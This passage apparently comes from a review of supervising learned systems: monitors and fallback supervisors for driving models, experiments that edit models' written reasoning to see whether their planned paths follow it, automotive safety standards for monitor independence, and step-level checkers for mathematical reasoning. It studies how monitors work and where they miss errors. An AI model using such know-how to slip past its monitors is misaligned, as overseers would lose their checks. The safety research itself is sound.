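The only driving test with camera images evaluated the detector alone, with no car waiting for its answers. It used simulated scenes based on real failures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. A detector using embeddings from Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter language model, caught 95% of the anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5%. GPT-4, answering directly, caught 74% with a false alarm rate of 19%. A much smaller embedding model was about eleven times faster than Mistral but missed 31% of the anomalies.

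For these comparisons, the simulator supplied a correct list of objects. On the road, the detector and the language model would miss whatever the perception software missed, as Vitelli and colleagues' rule layer would. A detector that took its embeddings directly from images did not depend on that software, and it caught 86% of the anomalies, again with 5% false alarms. But when its memory contained no images from the test routes, its false alarm rate rose to 57%, because it treated unfamiliar scenery as an anomaly. A car that regularly drives down new streets would need a detector with a much broader memory.

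### Shorter reasoning

Much of the later work tries to reduce the delay at its source. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 130 methods for reasoning in driving models, most of which put the reasoning inside the driving model instead of in a separate supervisor. One method, AdaThinkDrive, writes out its reasoning only for some scenes. Another, OneVL, replaces the written text with six internal representations trained to carry the same kind of information. On a planning benchmark, OneVL took 4.46 seconds and scored 88.84, while a version that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds and scored 88.29. This cuts the time by about a third without lowering the score, but a car at 20 m/s still travels 89 metres in 4.46 seconds.

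Reasoning only in difficult scenes lowers the average delay but may not lower *K*, which depends on the longest delay. The model still reasons at length in the scenes where the car is most likely to need a quick answer. Tang and colleagues therefore ask developers to specify what starts the extra reasoning, where its result enters the system, how the system checks that result, and what the car does if the result is missing or late. They offer this as design guidance and do not claim that existing systems meet it.

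Developers can also train a driving model on written reasoning and then run it without generating any. For *nuReasoning* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues collected 20,000 clips of unusual driving situations, with explanations of the scene, the driver's decision and the likely results of other actions. Adding these explanations to a driving model's training improved its planning even when the researchers switched off its text output afterwards. Switching off the text avoids the delay of generating it, but leaves a supervisor with no reasoning to read.

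### A test for whether reasoning controls the path

In Sinha and colleagues' design, the language model's answer controls the robot because the planner carries out the fallback that the model chooses. Many newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write a short explanation, and then generate a path, all in one system, but nothing forces the path to follow the explanation. If the model writes that the car will stop for a pedestrian but generates a path that continues through the crossing, a supervisor that reads only the explanation will approve a dangerous action.

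Tang and colleagues propose testing whether a model's reasoning affects its action by changing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes as the new text predicts. Researchers should also change irrelevant text, which should not affect the action. The survey adds that the edited reasoning must still be plausible, because a model's reaction to nonsense reveals little about its normal behaviour, and that researchers should judge the response only at the level of detail the text specifies. For example, an instruction to give way should produce some form of giving way, but it does not determine every point on the path.

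A supervisor needs evidence that the model's description of the scene is accurate and that the planned path depends on it. The model may describe a pedestrian accurately but plan a path without using that description. It may also plan from a false description, which makes the car dangerous.

Comparing models trained with and without reasoning cannot show whether a finished model uses the reasoning it writes while driving. Huang and colleagues found that training on explanations helped planning, while an earlier study by Song and colleagues found that planning could remain strong without generated reasoning. Either result could hold whether or not the finished model uses what it writes.

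### What happened when researchers edited the reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran such interventions on four driving models. They took the reasoning that a model had written, edited it, and made the model generate a new path from the same images. They also gave the model a paraphrase with the original meaning, since a change of wording alone can move the path slightly. If *D* is the average distance between two paths, the effect of an edit is

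Δ = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original).

For scale, they measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. The average effects, in metres, included:

| Model and test data | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
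| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

A rewritten decision might change "nudge left" to "nudge right". For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning moved the path further than rewriting the decision did. ORION's path moved no further after a rewrite than after a paraphrase. This is less surprising because ORION's planner uses an internal representation and does not use the written text directly.

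Alpamayo-1.5, a model from NVIDIA, responded to the meaning of its reasoning much more consistently. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but was trained further with reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the connection between its reasoning and its actions. Even for Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect of changing the reasoning was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

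That comparison may understate the connection. Blanking the cameras removes nearly all information about the road, whereas changing a left nudge to a right one should move the car only a short distance. The measurements also show how far the path moved but not whether it moved in the direction the new text described, so they answer only part of Tang and colleagues' question.

Some edits also contradict the images. If the text says the road is clear while the camera shows a pedestrian, a model that ignores the text is making the safer choice. But a weak response to the text makes it harder for a supervisor to predict the car's path from the text or correct the car by rewriting it.

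### When the stated direction is wrong

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs in which the model said it would move left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both slightly under half. Some of these apparent mismatches may come from the measurement. A car that nudges left on a road curving to the right can still end up to the right of its original heading, and the published examples of Alpamayo's reasoning include several such nudges.

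AutoVLA's text thus predicts the car's direction well, although changing the text has little effect on the car's path. The text and the path probably share a cause, such as the driving instruction. A supervisor could use the text to anticipate a turn, but could not reliably prevent the turn by correcting the text. With Alpamayo-1.5, correcting the text would have more effect on the path, but reading it would barely help a supervisor predict whether the car will end up on the left or the right.

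A supervisor could instead compare the stated direction with the planned path and reject any mismatch. For Alpamayo-1.5, this rule would have rejected 84 of the 155 paths, which is far too many for a car in traffic unless most of those paths were dangerous. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate check when there is a mismatch, without assuming that either the text or the path is correct.

### Changing the scene

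Researchers can also edit the images instead of the text. Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had named as the reason for its action, erased it along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared 425 such cases for AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new reasoning no longer cited the missing object, which suggests that the models' explanations depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated action from a right nudge to a left nudge but kept nearly the same path. The researchers do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

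*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from hiding objects. People changed their driving decisions only when the hidden object was relevant, while the models changed theirs about as often whether or not it was relevant. A model may therefore stop mentioning a hidden object without distinguishing whether it mattered to the decision.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested that distinction directly. At a junction, a green light is the reason the car can proceed. A pedestrian beside the crossing does not affect the car yet but could by stepping out, while a car parked to one side is irrelevant. Models must tell such cases apart and predict the car's path if something in the scene were different.

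The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Accuracy on the questions did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the planned paths. With so few models, the researchers could have detected only a strong correlation, so a modest one could exist. Even so, a developer cannot assume that the model with the best answers will also plan the best path. When the researchers described a change to the scene, most models either overreacted or kept their original path.

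### Should the path train the language part?

The weak connection between text and path may depend partly on how developers train the two parts of a driving model. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose language part interprets images and writes the reasoning. Its "action expert" turns the language part's internal representations into a path. Neither part can reject the other's output, so neither supervises the other, and the experiment does not measure a supervisor's miss rate or independence.

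During training, software calculates how each adjustable number in a network contributes to an error, and uses the result, called a gradient, to adjust that number. The training error here is the sum

*L* = *L*_text + *L*_path,

where *L*_text comes from the language part's predictions and *L*_path from the action expert's path. In the coupled arm, *L*_path adjusts both parts, so the language part learns to represent whatever the action expert needs. In the insulated arm, *L*_path adjusts only the action expert. Developers often choose insulation because they fear that gradients from a new, untrained action expert will damage what the language part already knows.

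The language part can also learn about driving by predicting the future path as a series of discrete symbols called action tokens. Many insulated models receive this extra training, which makes it hard to tell what insulation contributes. Hancock and colleagues therefore trained both arms with and without action tokens, keeping the architecture and the rest of the training the same.

Without action tokens, coupling reduced the average path error by about 26% on 1,434 ordinary scenes and 24% on 273 unusual ones. With action tokens, the coupled and insulated models differed little, and the insulated model was slightly more accurate on ordinary scenes. These tests compare a predicted path with a recorded human drive, so the model's choices do not affect what happens next.

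The closed-loop test let the model drive a simulated car through 827 scenes, five times each. These are the results when both parts trained together from the start, with the quality of the reasoning on the recorded scenes in the last two rows:

| Measure | Insulated, no action tokens | Coupled, no action tokens | Insulated, action tokens | Coupled, action tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress along the route | 42.5% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
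| At-fault collisions | 18.7% | 12.7% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Reasoning passed, ordinary scenes | 56.6% | 63.5% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Reasoning passed, unusual scenes | 36.3% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 42.5% |

Coupling improved progress with and without action tokens, though it made little difference to path error when the tokens were present. Small differences in a path can accumulate when each action affects the situation the car faces next. The simulator also ended a drive when the car strayed four metres from the human driver's route, so the progress score partly rewards staying close to that route.

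Coupling did not consistently harm the reasoning, which is the harm insulation is meant to prevent. A separate classifier passed each reasoning trace that matched a reference explanation closely enough. With action tokens, the coupled and insulated models had almost equal pass rates. Without them, the coupled model passed more often on ordinary scenes, and the small difference on unusual scenes was well within the test's uncertainty.

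The safety results were more mixed when one part trained alone before the other joined it. With action tokens, coupling raised at-fault collisions from 6.1% to 9.7% when the action expert trained first, and from 7.6% to 11.7% when the language part trained first. Progress rose by less than three percentage points in the first case and did not improve in the second. A developer who looked only at path error or progress could choose the version that crashes more often.

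Hancock and colleagues trained each combination only once because each run took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Differences of a few percentage points might change if they repeated the training. The driving tests also used a single model family and no real cars.

The pass rate for reasoning measures whether an explanation resembles a good one, so a model can pass even if the text has no effect on its path. Alpamayo-R1, whose stated direction matched its path less than half the time, uses an insulated design. Coupling, which sends gradients from the path into the language part, might improve that match, or it might improve the path without connecting it more closely to the text. Hancock and colleagues did not edit their models' reasoning to find out. Applying Manalu and colleagues' edits to all four versions would show whether coupling makes the car's path depend on the written reasoning.

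## What road-vehicle safety standards require of a supervisor

A carmaker that puts a supervisor in a production car has to convince an assessor that the supervisor will act in time and will not fail together with the system it checks. The main standard is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics or software. Later documents cover learned components and hazards that arise without a malfunction.

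Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could still prevent the harm. Together, these ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

A driverless car has no driver to prevent the harm, so its main driving software will probably need the strictest level. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, doubt that current methods could prove such complicated, partly learned software safe. Adding a second version would not solve the problem, because it would be just as hard to prove safe, both versions might fail for the same reason, and designers would still have to decide what the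 car does when the two disagree. Törngren and colleagues instead propose a simpler supervisor, for which the standard's rules about time, detection and independence become important.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A safety mechanism is anything that detects or controls faults, such as a monitor. The total time to detect a fault and react to it must fit within the interval.

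Suppose a car enters a bend of 200 metres radius at 20 m/s, and its planner freezes with the wheel pointing straight ahead. Relative to the lane, the car drifts outwards with an acceleration of *v*²/*r*, or 2 m/s². If it started with 0.85 metres between its side and the lane marking, it crosses the marking after 0.92 seconds, which is the fault-tolerant time interval. A monitor that should receive a signal from the planner every tenth of a second, and raises an alarm after three missing signals, takes up to 0.3 seconds to detect the fault. If a backup controller then needs another 0.3 seconds to take over the steering, the total is at most 0.6 seconds, so the design passes because this is shorter than the interval.

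The backup has to take hold well before the 0.92-second limit, because the car keeps drifting until the backup has stopped its outward motion. At 0.6 seconds the car has drifted 0.36 metres and is moving outwards at 1.2 m/s. If the backup can steer 2 m/s² harder than the bend requires, it stops the drift after another 0.36 metres, just inside the lane. To keep the car in the lane, it has to take hold within about 0.65 seconds. A backup that took hold after 0.7 seconds would meet the 0.92-second limit, but the car would leave the lane. The standard counts the reaction as complete once the car reaches a safe state or begins emergency operation, so engineers must also show that the emergency operation is safe from the point where it begins. The recoverable set in Simplex imposes the same requirement.

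The interval starts when the fault occurs, even if nothing has detected it yet. A monitor that runs a self-test once a second can therefore take up to a second to start checking for the fault, which is too slow for this hazard however accurate the test is.

### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the percentage of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. Suppose a computer has 500 dangerous failures per billion hours. A monitor with 99% coverage leaves 5 of them, and one with 90% coverage leaves 50. At ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than 10 per billion hours for all the hardware behind a safety goal, so the monitor with 90% coverage misses the target even if no other part ever fails.

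A monitor can also break without anyone noticing, because the car drives normally until the planner fails too. ISO 26262 calls this a latent fault and sets a separate target for finding such faults, which is 90% at ASIL D. In Törngren and colleagues' design, the supervisor can regularly signal to the main driving software that it is still running. If the signal stops, the main software brings the car to a safe condition while it still can.

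Diagnostic coverage measures something different from the miss rate. It is the share of hardware failures that a monitor detects, weighted by how often each occurs. If a planner misjudges a cyclist's path while running on a healthy chip, there is no hardware failure to detect. A monitor could therefore have 99% diagnostic coverage and still let through most of the planner's dangerous paths.

### Splitting a requirement between planner and monitor

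ISO 26262 lets engineers split one strict safety requirement between two elements, a method called ASIL decomposition. A level D requirement can become two level B requirements, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. The last option is attractive to a developer with a learned planner, because the planner can be software that nobody can prove safe, provided that a small monitor meets the full level D requirement.

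Each element in the split must satisfy the original requirement by itself, so two monitors that each catch half of the dangerous paths do not qualify. A rule about the distance to the car in front, such as the one in RSS, could take over the requirement not to hit that car, but the planner would keep its full level for pedestrians who cross from the side. The split must also keep the targets for hardware failures at the original level.

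The other condition is that the two elements are sufficiently independent. This means engineers have looked for causes that could make both fail, and have either found none that would violate the original requirement or controlled each one they found. The analysis covers common causes, such as a power cut that stops both elements, and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes the other to fail.

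### Coupling factors

In ISO 26262, a coupling factor is a shared characteristic or relationship that makes the failures of two elements depend on each other. For AI supervisors, the word "coupling" is used more broadly and also covers useful links, such as access to the planner's intentions and the authority to brake. An engineer who gives a monitor more access to the planner is therefore adding a link that the analysis of dependent failures has to examine.

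The standard lists several classes of coupling factor, including shared resources, shared information inputs, parts of identical type, and systematic coupling, where two elements contain the same mistake because people developed them in the same way. Suppose a learned planner and its learned monitor share a camera, a processor and training data. The analysis might look like this:

| Shared item | Class | How both could fail | What would remove the shared cause |
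|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | shared information input | mud on the lens hides a pedestrian from both | a separate sensor for the monitor, preferably a radar or lidar mounted elsewhere |
| Processor | shared resource | the chip overheats or loses power | a second processor with its own power supply |
| Processor | shared resource, cascading failure | the planner uses so much computing time that the monitor's verdict comes late | a second processor, or a partition that reserves time and memory for the monitor |
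| Training data | systematic coupling | neither model has learned to recognise an overturned lorry | a monitor based on physical rules and direct distance measurements |

Some cheaper measures protect against only some shared causes of failure. Numbering each image reveals a frozen camera but not a muddy lens, because the obscured images still arrive on time and in sequence. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used can stop a neural controller from taking the computing time its supervisor needs, but both stop if the chip they share loses power. A second camera of the same model guards against a random electrical fault in the first, but low sun can blind both.

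Training data is the hardest of the three to deal with. If the developer trains the monitor on recordings from other cities, labelled by a different team, the two models will probably share fewer blind spots. But both datasets may lack overturned lorries because they are rare everywhere. An engineer can check that two chips have separate power supplies, but nobody can confirm by inspection that the two networks fail in different cases. Aviation had a similar problem with programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. Törngren and colleagues note that aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on this method because its effect is hard to quantify.

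The finished analysis is usually a list of causes with a measure against each, and engineers judge whether the list is complete. It does not have to include a measured correlation between the planner's errors and the monitor's misses. This is reasonable for power supplies, which fail in well-known ways, but when the planner and monitor are both neural networks, it leaves out the most informative test, which is to collect the planner's real errors and count how many the monitor misses.

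### Hazards without a broken part

No component broke in Uber's car in Tempe, but its software had no provision for a person crossing away from a crosswalk. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses functions that are incompletely specified or don't perform well enough, and the conditions that trigger the problem, such as low sun, spray or an unusual vehicle.

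These shortcomings need a different analysis because they depend on the situation. Törngren and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes faults occur independently of what is happening on the road. If a chip fails once in a million hours, and the failure is dangerous only during the 1% of driving time when someone is crossing ahead, a dangerous failure occurs once in 100 million hours. But a camera that cannot pick out pedestrians against low sun fails every time one crosses against low sun. The developer cannot multiply the two figures, because the situation that makes the failure dangerous also causes it.

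ISO 21448 requires the developer to search for triggering conditions, improve the function or restrict where it may operate, and then test for hazardous situations nobody has thought of. The developer must also set a criterion for how much risk may remain. For a supervisor, the search has to cover both misses and false alarms.

Three other documents add to this:

| Document | What it adds | What it means for a learned monitor |
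|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | safety requirements, data and evidence for AI components in road vehicles | the developer must justify what the training and test data contain, and what they lack |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | a safety process for the whole automated driving system | the monitor's requirements follow from the risk that the developer accepts for the whole car |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, reviewed by an independent assessor | the developer must argue that the monitor works and track in service whether the argument still holds |

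Under a draft of ISO/TS 5083, developers define the automated feature, then the criteria for acceptable risk, and then the safety requirements. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, has long lists of hazards and mistakes that a safety case must address. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate or miss rate, but it does require indicators that show whether an assumption has failed. For example, if a safety case assumes that a monitor rejects fewer than one safe path in 100,000, the developer must keep counting rejections after the cars are on the road.

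### Can a learned monitor qualify?

A learned monitor can meet the hardware requirements of ISO 26262 like any other program, because they apply to the chip it runs on. The software requirements are harder to meet because they rely on reviewing code and testing it against a written specification. Törngren and colleagues observe that a trained network offers little for a reviewer to read, and that developers train it on examples because they cannot write the full specification.

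ISO/PAS 8800 offers another route, which relies on evidence about data and measured performance. This evidence can support a moderate claim, but stronger claims need much more of it. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the planner's dangerous errors, a developer needs to test it on about 3,000 of those errors and see no misses. If the planner makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, collecting 3,000 takes 30 million hours of driving. A planner that makes fewer errors would require even more driving. The developer can create artificial errors instead, but these may be much easier for a monitor to catch than real ones, as Anthropic found with the classifier in Claude Code.

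*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a critical system, which typically must fail less than once in a billion demands. Engineers normally also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a neural network. The paper therefore proposes surrounding the learned parts with simpler guards that engineers can verify, as in Simplex.

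They acknowledge that a guard for a car can hardly do without learned perception, so they suggest layers of guards. The first guard may use some AI, and a simpler or different guard checks it, and so on until the last guard, which is conventional software. For example, a learned monitor that recognises pedestrians could sit above a small program that brakes for any solid object within stopping distance. The developer would claim only a modest miss rate for the learned monitor, and the small program would have to meet the strictest requirement. Protection at that strictest level would then cover only the hazards that the small program can detect. The 32-line lidar monitor that Jackson and colleagues built has the same weakness.

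### When the supervisor should take over

Törngren and colleagues divide the driving computer into a main channel, which handles normal driving, and a supervisor channel with its own reliable sensors. The supervisor continuously prepares a safe manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop or a move to the roadside, so that the manoeuvre can start at once. Simply stopping would be dangerous in a tunnel or the fast lane of a motorway.

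They give the supervisor two sets of limits to check. Internal limits concern the health of the main channel and the vehicle. The main channel may report an error itself, or the supervisor may notice that the car is not following the path that the main channel planned. External limits concern the traffic situation. If *m* is the observed situation, the supervisor estimates the risk *R* over the next Δ*t* seconds, where Δ*t* is a reasonable time to react, and requires

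*R*(*m*, Δ*t*) < *R*_max.

High risk alone is not a sufficient reason to take over, because another driver may have caused it and the main channel may already be dealing with it. The rules work out as follows:

| What the supervisor observes | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The main channel reports an error or fails a check | a fault in the main channel | supervisor takes over |
| Risk passes the limit in normal traffic | an error that the internal checks missed | supervisor takes over |
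| Risk passes the limit because another car swerves | the other driver | main channel performs its own safety manoeuvre |
| Another car swerves and the main channel does nothing, or fails a check during its manoeuvre | a fault in the main channel | supervisor takes over |

The supervisor cannot at first distinguish the cases in the third and fourth rows. If it waits half a second to see whether the main channel reacts, a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 10 metres. Törngren and colleagues shorten the wait by having the main channel send its planned path, including any safety manoeuvre, so the supervisor can detect a response before the car begins to carry it out. The main channel also sends its list of nearby objects. Under the standard's analysis, that list is a shared information input, so the supervisor also needs its separate sensors.

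The design does not settle one important case, in which the main channel is running normally but fails to recognise a pedestrian. The channel's internal checks would pass, so only the supervisor's own sensors could reveal the risk. Törngren and colleagues say that simpler, more cautious perception in the supervisor might catch some of these errors but would also raise false alarms. Every false alarm would end the journey, because their supervisor, unlike Auto GCAS, never hands control back. They leave the question for further research. They describe their work as a position paper and had not yet built or tested the design.

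### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted for the first global requirements for automated driving systems, in two versions. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in places where authorities approve a vehicle before sale, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, each of which decides whether to put it into national law.

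Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. The official guidance on interpreting it will be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), from a website that tracks these negotiations.

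The regulation requires the driving system to respond to its own failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposed explanation of what this covers: warnings from other systems in the car, faults that give no warning but that a driver would notice, and faults inside the driving system. The second group is demanding because a human driver can feel a soft tyre or hear a grinding brake without a warning light, and the car now needs some way to detect the same faults.

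Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, reports that the draft mandates no particular technology. A manufacturer can therefore choose whether to use a separate supervisor for the checking. The draft requires the system to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. The emergency logic in Uber's Tempe car would have failed that requirement because it braked hard only if braking could prevent the collision.

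The fallback depends on whether the feature relies on a person to take over on request, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software. If that person is missing or fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a controlled and safe state. Regulators have to decide how a manufacturer proves that this works. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposes asking manufacturers to justify the scenarios they chose for testing the fallback, and removing earlier references to the number of test users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

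Manufacturers must also report failures in service, including a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition. The engineering society SAE pointed out a gap in this rule, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The text did not require a report if the car reached that condition but stopped in an unsafe place, such as a level crossing, or if it caused conflicts on the way there.

The rules also affect how developers can train a supervisor. According to a document on AI listed by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated driving systems do not learn on the road. A retrained system is a new version, which the developer must validate and assess again before sending it to cars. A developer can still train a planner and monitor together before deployment, but each retraining then changes both. If the developer keeps the monitor fixed while improving the planner, much of the evidence for the monitor can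 carry over, but the developer must still check that the monitor catches the new planner's errors.

### Disputes about the rules

One objection to the UN regulation is that it contains few numbers. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and relies on the manufacturer's safety case, audits and in-service monitoring. According to Mondaq, the general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Two companies could therefore both satisfy an authority even if one's supervisor had ten times the miss rate of the other's, as long as each made a persuasive case for its whole car.

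Supporters reply that fixed tests do not suit a technology that changes quickly and varies widely between companies. In comments on the draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. Developers may also train their systems to pass a fixed test. But a regulator could avoid most of that problem by requiring manufacturers to publish a supervisor's measured miss rate and false alarm rate without setting a limit on either. China is already writing more detailed provisions into its national rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The UN working group also plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to another GlobalAutoRegs entry.

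The role of people who back up automated cars is also disputed. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* defines a supervisor as someone who must notice a problem and step in even if the vehicle does not request help. A person who tells a robotaxi the colour of a traffic light when the car prompts them has a different role, because the car controls when they are consulted. The same is true of the person who takes over on request under the UN regulation. If the driving system does not detect its own mistake, it sends no request, and that person provides no protection against the mistake.

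Koopman, a main author of UL 4600, also criticises the SAE levels, the common scale from 0 to 5 for how much of the driving a car does itself. A car at level 4 should need no human driver, but in practice people advise it remotely, rescue it when it is stuck and sometimes drive it, so the level is a poor guide to who is checking the car. Under industry guidance from 2023, remote assistants cannot perform safety-critical functions such as driving, and companies use this to argue that assistants have no responsibility for safety. Koopman replies that if an assistant calls a red light green and the car drives on, the assistant's answer contributed to the danger. The companies are right that an assistant who answers occasional questions cannot supervise the car continuously. The onboard supervisor is therefore more important, because it may be the only thing monitoring the car when the car makes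 a mistake without requesting help.

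## Step-by-step checkers of mathematical reasoning

Much of the research on training one model to judge another model's reasoning has used mathematics, because language models make thousands of errors in it, a program can often compare the final answer with a known one, and the supervisor can take another minute without putting anyone in danger. By contrast, the developer of a driving monitor may wait years for enough real errors to measure how many the monitor misses. In this research, the supervised system, which writes the solutions, is called the generator, and the supervisor is called a checker or verifier.

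Developers train an outcome reward model to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, so it learns to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through invalid steps. For example, a student can correctly simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, which is not a valid method. A process reward model scores each step, so it can mark the crossing out as wrong.

### Human labels on each step

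The best-known early process reward model came from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people read solutions by a model based on GPT-4 and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. For most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first negative step, because steps that build on a mistake are hard to call right or wrong. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

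Labelling a solution with an obvious blunder does little to improve the checker. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current checker rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the checker must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, each label on a solution selected this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The checker scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities it gives each step. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and if one of them falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.25. Multiplying also penalises length, so twenty sound steps at 0.98 score 0.67, less than the 0.69 for a five-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.75 and the rest at 0.98.

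The main test used 500 competition problems. The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each, the checker chose one, and a program marked its final answer. The process checker chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome checker did only slightly better than a majority vote among the answers, and it fell further behind the process checker as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process checker scored 72.9%, the outcome checker 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

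These two checkers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large process checker in place of human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results. When a long solution is wrong, a final-answer label leaves the model to work out where the mistake is, while a step label gives the location. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equal on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the study's much smaller supply of step labels.

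### Automatic labels

Human labels are expensive, and the price rises with the difficulty of the problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a second language model, the completer. The completer starts from a given step and finishes the solution *N* times. If *M* of the continuations reach the known answer, the step receives one of two labels:

soft label = *M*/*N*

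hard label = 1 if *M* is at least 1; otherwise 0.

Take the question of how many prime numbers there are between 1 and 10. The answer is four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose the completer continues eight times from each of these steps, with invented but plausible results:

| Step | Is it correct? | Continuations that reach 4 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Test each number for divisors." | yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
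| "The primes are 1, 3, 5 and 7." | no | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| "The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9." | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| "Every odd number is prime, so there are five." | no | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second step wrongly includes 1 and leaves out 2, but the two errors cancel, so the step gets a better soft label than the correct step above it. From the third step, one continuation corrected the mistake by factoring 9 as 3 × 3, and a single correction is enough for a hard label of 1. Conversely, if a correct step leaves work that is too hard for the completer, every continuation fails and the step counts as wrong. *SCAN* (2025) traces the noise in such labels mainly to the completer's limits.

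Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. If the completer repairs a given mistake one time in ten, at least one of four continuations repairs it 34% of the time, and at least one of sixteen does so 81% of the time. Soft labels instead become more exact with more continuations, though they still measure only the chance of reaching the answer.

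The method also requires a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, reduces this by repeatedly halving the solution to find the first wrong step. If the middle step of a sixteen-step solution still leads to the right answer, the search assumes the error comes later. Finding the error this way takes about four tests instead of sixteen. The shortcut has the same weakness as the labels, because a single continuation that reaches the right answer by luck sends the search into the wrong half.

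The *Math-Shepherd* checker was better at choosing among solutions to competition problems than a checker trained on PRM800K. It had four times as much training data, and its labels came from solutions by models like the ones being tested, while PRM800K covers solutions by a GPT-4 model. A supervisor trained on the errors of the system it oversees has an advantage over one trained on another system's errors. But the test counted only final answers, which were also the source of the automatic labels.

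### Tests of error-finding

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Alibaba built *ProcessBench*, a test that covers the individual steps of a solution. They collected 3,400 solutions by twelve language models and had experts with doctoral-level mathematics mark the first error in each, if there was one. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three experts agreed.

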